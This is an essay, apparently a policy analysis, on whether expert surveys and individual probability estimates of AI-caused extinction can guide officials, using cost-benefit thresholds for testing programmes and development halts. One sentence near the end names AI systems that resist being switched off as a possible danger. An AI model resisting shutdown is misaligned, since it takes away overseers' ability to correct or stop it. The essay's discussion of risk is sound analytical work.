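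The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues provides little support for this idea. On a question about training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. The survey also asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, which calls for a prediction. O'Donovan and colleagues also praise another survey, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce such an intelligence. "Unlikely" is also a probability, though a vaguer one than a percentage. Their objection is therefore stronger against treating a percentage as expert knowledge than against asking researchers what they expect.

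Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, gives two reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* for surveying researchers even if their forecasts are unreliable. The first is that the survey refutes the belief that nobody in the field is worried, which would otherwise give the public a strong reason to feel reassured. This argument doesn't require any respondent to be right about the risk.

Grace's second reason is that every policy depends on a guess about the future. A government that decides not to regulate is guessing too, usually without saying so, and Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. She is right that refusing to use numbers doesn't avoid the guess. The US government had no agreed probability when it paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, and letting the work continue would also have meant guessing. But this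 doesn't show that the survey's guess is the best one available. Grace calls the figures rough estimates, and thinks more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

### When the figure matters

Whether officials need an accurate figure depends on the decision. A precaution is worthwhile if

p > C ÷ (r × L)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, C is the cost of the precaution, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

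Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and that this would remove 1% of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. If the risk is 0.4%, about the superforecasters' median in the XPT, the programme would save 320,000 lives on average, at about $31,000 each. If the risk is 5%, as in the ESPAI, it would save 4 million lives on average, at $2,500 each. Even if the government values a life at only $1 million, the programme is worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 8,000, so officials don't need to know which estimate is right.

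Now suppose that governments can halt AI development for many years. The halt would remove half of the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million lives. If the risk is 5%, the halt saves 200 million lives and is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.4%, it saves 16 million and does more harm than good.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Lives saved at 0.4% | Lives saved at 5% | Worthwhile above |
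|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | $10 billion | 1% | 320,000 | 4 million | 0.0125% |
| Long halt | 50 million lives | 50% | 16 million | 200 million | 1.25% |

The estimates of the XPT's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a halt. But the threshold depends on other guesses. If a halt would cause 10 million deaths, it is worthwhile at a risk of either 0.4% or 5%, and if it would cause 300 million, it is worthwhile at neither. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, no probability of catastrophe could justify a halt. People who argue about the probability may be disagreeing about what a halt would do.

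Another commenter on their essay pointed out that an estimate may already assume some precautions. Someone who expects people to deflect any dangerous asteroid will give a low probability of dying from one, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection work. The ESPAI doesn't tell respondents what safety measures to assume. If many of them expect governments to act, their 5% estimate understates the risk of doing nothing.

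Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who might ever be born, the calculation can justify almost any sacrifice. With a thousand times as many lives at stake, the threshold for the halt falls from 1.25% to 0.00125%. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people who work in AI safety give ordinary probabilities such as 10% or 50%. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. These replies answer the objection that the probabilities are tiny, but not the objection that counting future people can outweigh everything else. The testing programme avoids both objections because it is worthwhile at 0.4% even if only people alive today count.

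The mathematician Timothy Gowers decided to act without settling on an estimate of the risk. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. He also calculates that mathematicians would save over eight million lives on average by reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1%.

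That calculation depends on an estimate of the risk, even though it appears not to. Gowers must mean 0.1 percentage points, which would be a fiftieth of a 5% risk but a quarter of a 0.4% risk, and it is much harder to believe that mathematicians could remove a quarter. If they removed a thousandth of the risk instead, they would save 400,000 lives at 5% and 32,000 at 0.4%. Either result could easily justify a seat on an advisory panel, so Gowers's decision is reasonable at both figures.

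### Single numbers and ranges

An official can use a range to estimate how much she might gain by learning more. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 4.9%. The overall risk is then 2.5%, so if she must decide today, she should support the halt. On average, the halt would save 100 million lives and lose 50 million, a net gain of 50 million. If she could first learn from research which figure is right, she would support the halt only at 4.9%, where the net gain is 146 million lives. The average gain would rise to 73 million, so the research would add 23 million lives to the average gain, provided that it didn't delay the halt. An official who is certain that the risk is 2.5% would gain nothing from the same research.

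Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, makes a stronger case for ranges. He calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that an average can mislead when its inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He prefers to show the whole spread, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The spread is more informative than any one number, but an official who must decide immediately can't replace the average with the most likely case. In the example above, she should still support the halt even though there is a 50% chance that the risk is only 0.1%.

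### One researcher's "more than 10%"

In September 2026, one person's estimate drew worldwide attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger made it in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from the company. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how extinction would happen.

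The estimate changed as others repeated it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) both moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about 4% by the end of 2030. A summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* attributed to Hubinger's company the belief that AI could kill everyone within a decade, although he had given the decade as his personal view.

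Politicians reacted within days. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) describes growing support in Congress for regulation. Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

Hubinger's estimate does not show what AI researchers in general believe. News outlets reported it because it was striking, and in a large field they can nearly always find someone with a striking view. A survey at least shows whether the view is common. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 1.1% chance by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than nine times as high, for a period that ends 14 years earlier. Experts may have become more worried since the XPT took place in 2022, but there is no reason to treat his estimate as typical.

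Hubinger, however, knows things about Anthropic's work that few survey respondents could know, and people can question him about his reasons. His statement that the company lacked a plan was arguably more useful to a lawmaker than the 10% estimate, because she could ask Anthropic for its plan and have other experts examine it.

Several critics objected to his giving a number at all. Shendruk calls such figures "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks combining them just turns many baseless numbers into one. Combining estimates can't correct an error that everyone shares, but when people make different errors, some cancel out. This is presumably why the XPT's medians were more accurate than its individual forecasters on short-run questions. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a percentage from a company's safety lead implies expertise and evidence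 that nobody has. He accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants researchers to warn the public without them.

Estimates given in words can be too vague to guide a decision. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take that to mean 1% and another 30%, which would put them on opposite sides of the threshold for a halt.

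*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. It also reports that he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling". Giving the number with that warning is probably the most honest way to state such an estimate, though headline writers are likely to keep the number and drop the warning.

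In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what the figures are for. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machines would supply it. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles. Similarly, an official who knew that the risk of extinction was exactly 5% would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses, cyberattacks or AI systems that resist being switched off.

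Harford sees more promise in a project that has AI systems forecast harms of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity, because people can check the forecasts of smaller harms. People might learn something about the larger harms from the smaller ones, as they do with asteroid impacts. But small and large asteroid impacts follow the same physics, whereas an accident that kills a thousand people may have little in common with a loss of control over AI.

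### Evidence of disagreement

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses a survey as evidence of what researchers think, not as a measurement of the risk. He cites the 2024 ESPAI, whose results seem to have gone online in September 2026. Over half of its 1,580 respondents, who were mostly academics with no company affiliation, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Alexander considers this evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. The survey supports him whether or not the respondents are right about the risk, because it shows that many people outside the companies are worried. It doesn't by itself establish his other claim, that they are "just as concerned" as experts inside the companies, because that would require comparing the two groups.

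Disagreement among experts can also help officials choose between policies. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. They would all support the testing programme, which is worthwhile above 0.0125%, but they would split over the halt, which is worthwhile above 1.25%. An official can learn this without deciding which expert is right, although superforecasters with estimates near zero might reject even the testing programme.

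Some decisions require a measurement of the risk. A finance ministry dividing a fixed budget between AI safety and pandemic preparedness has to compare the two dangers, and a tenfold error in either estimate could reverse the result. The ministry could use a survey to decide which risks to investigate first, but it would need better evidence than a survey's median answer to decide how much to spend on each.
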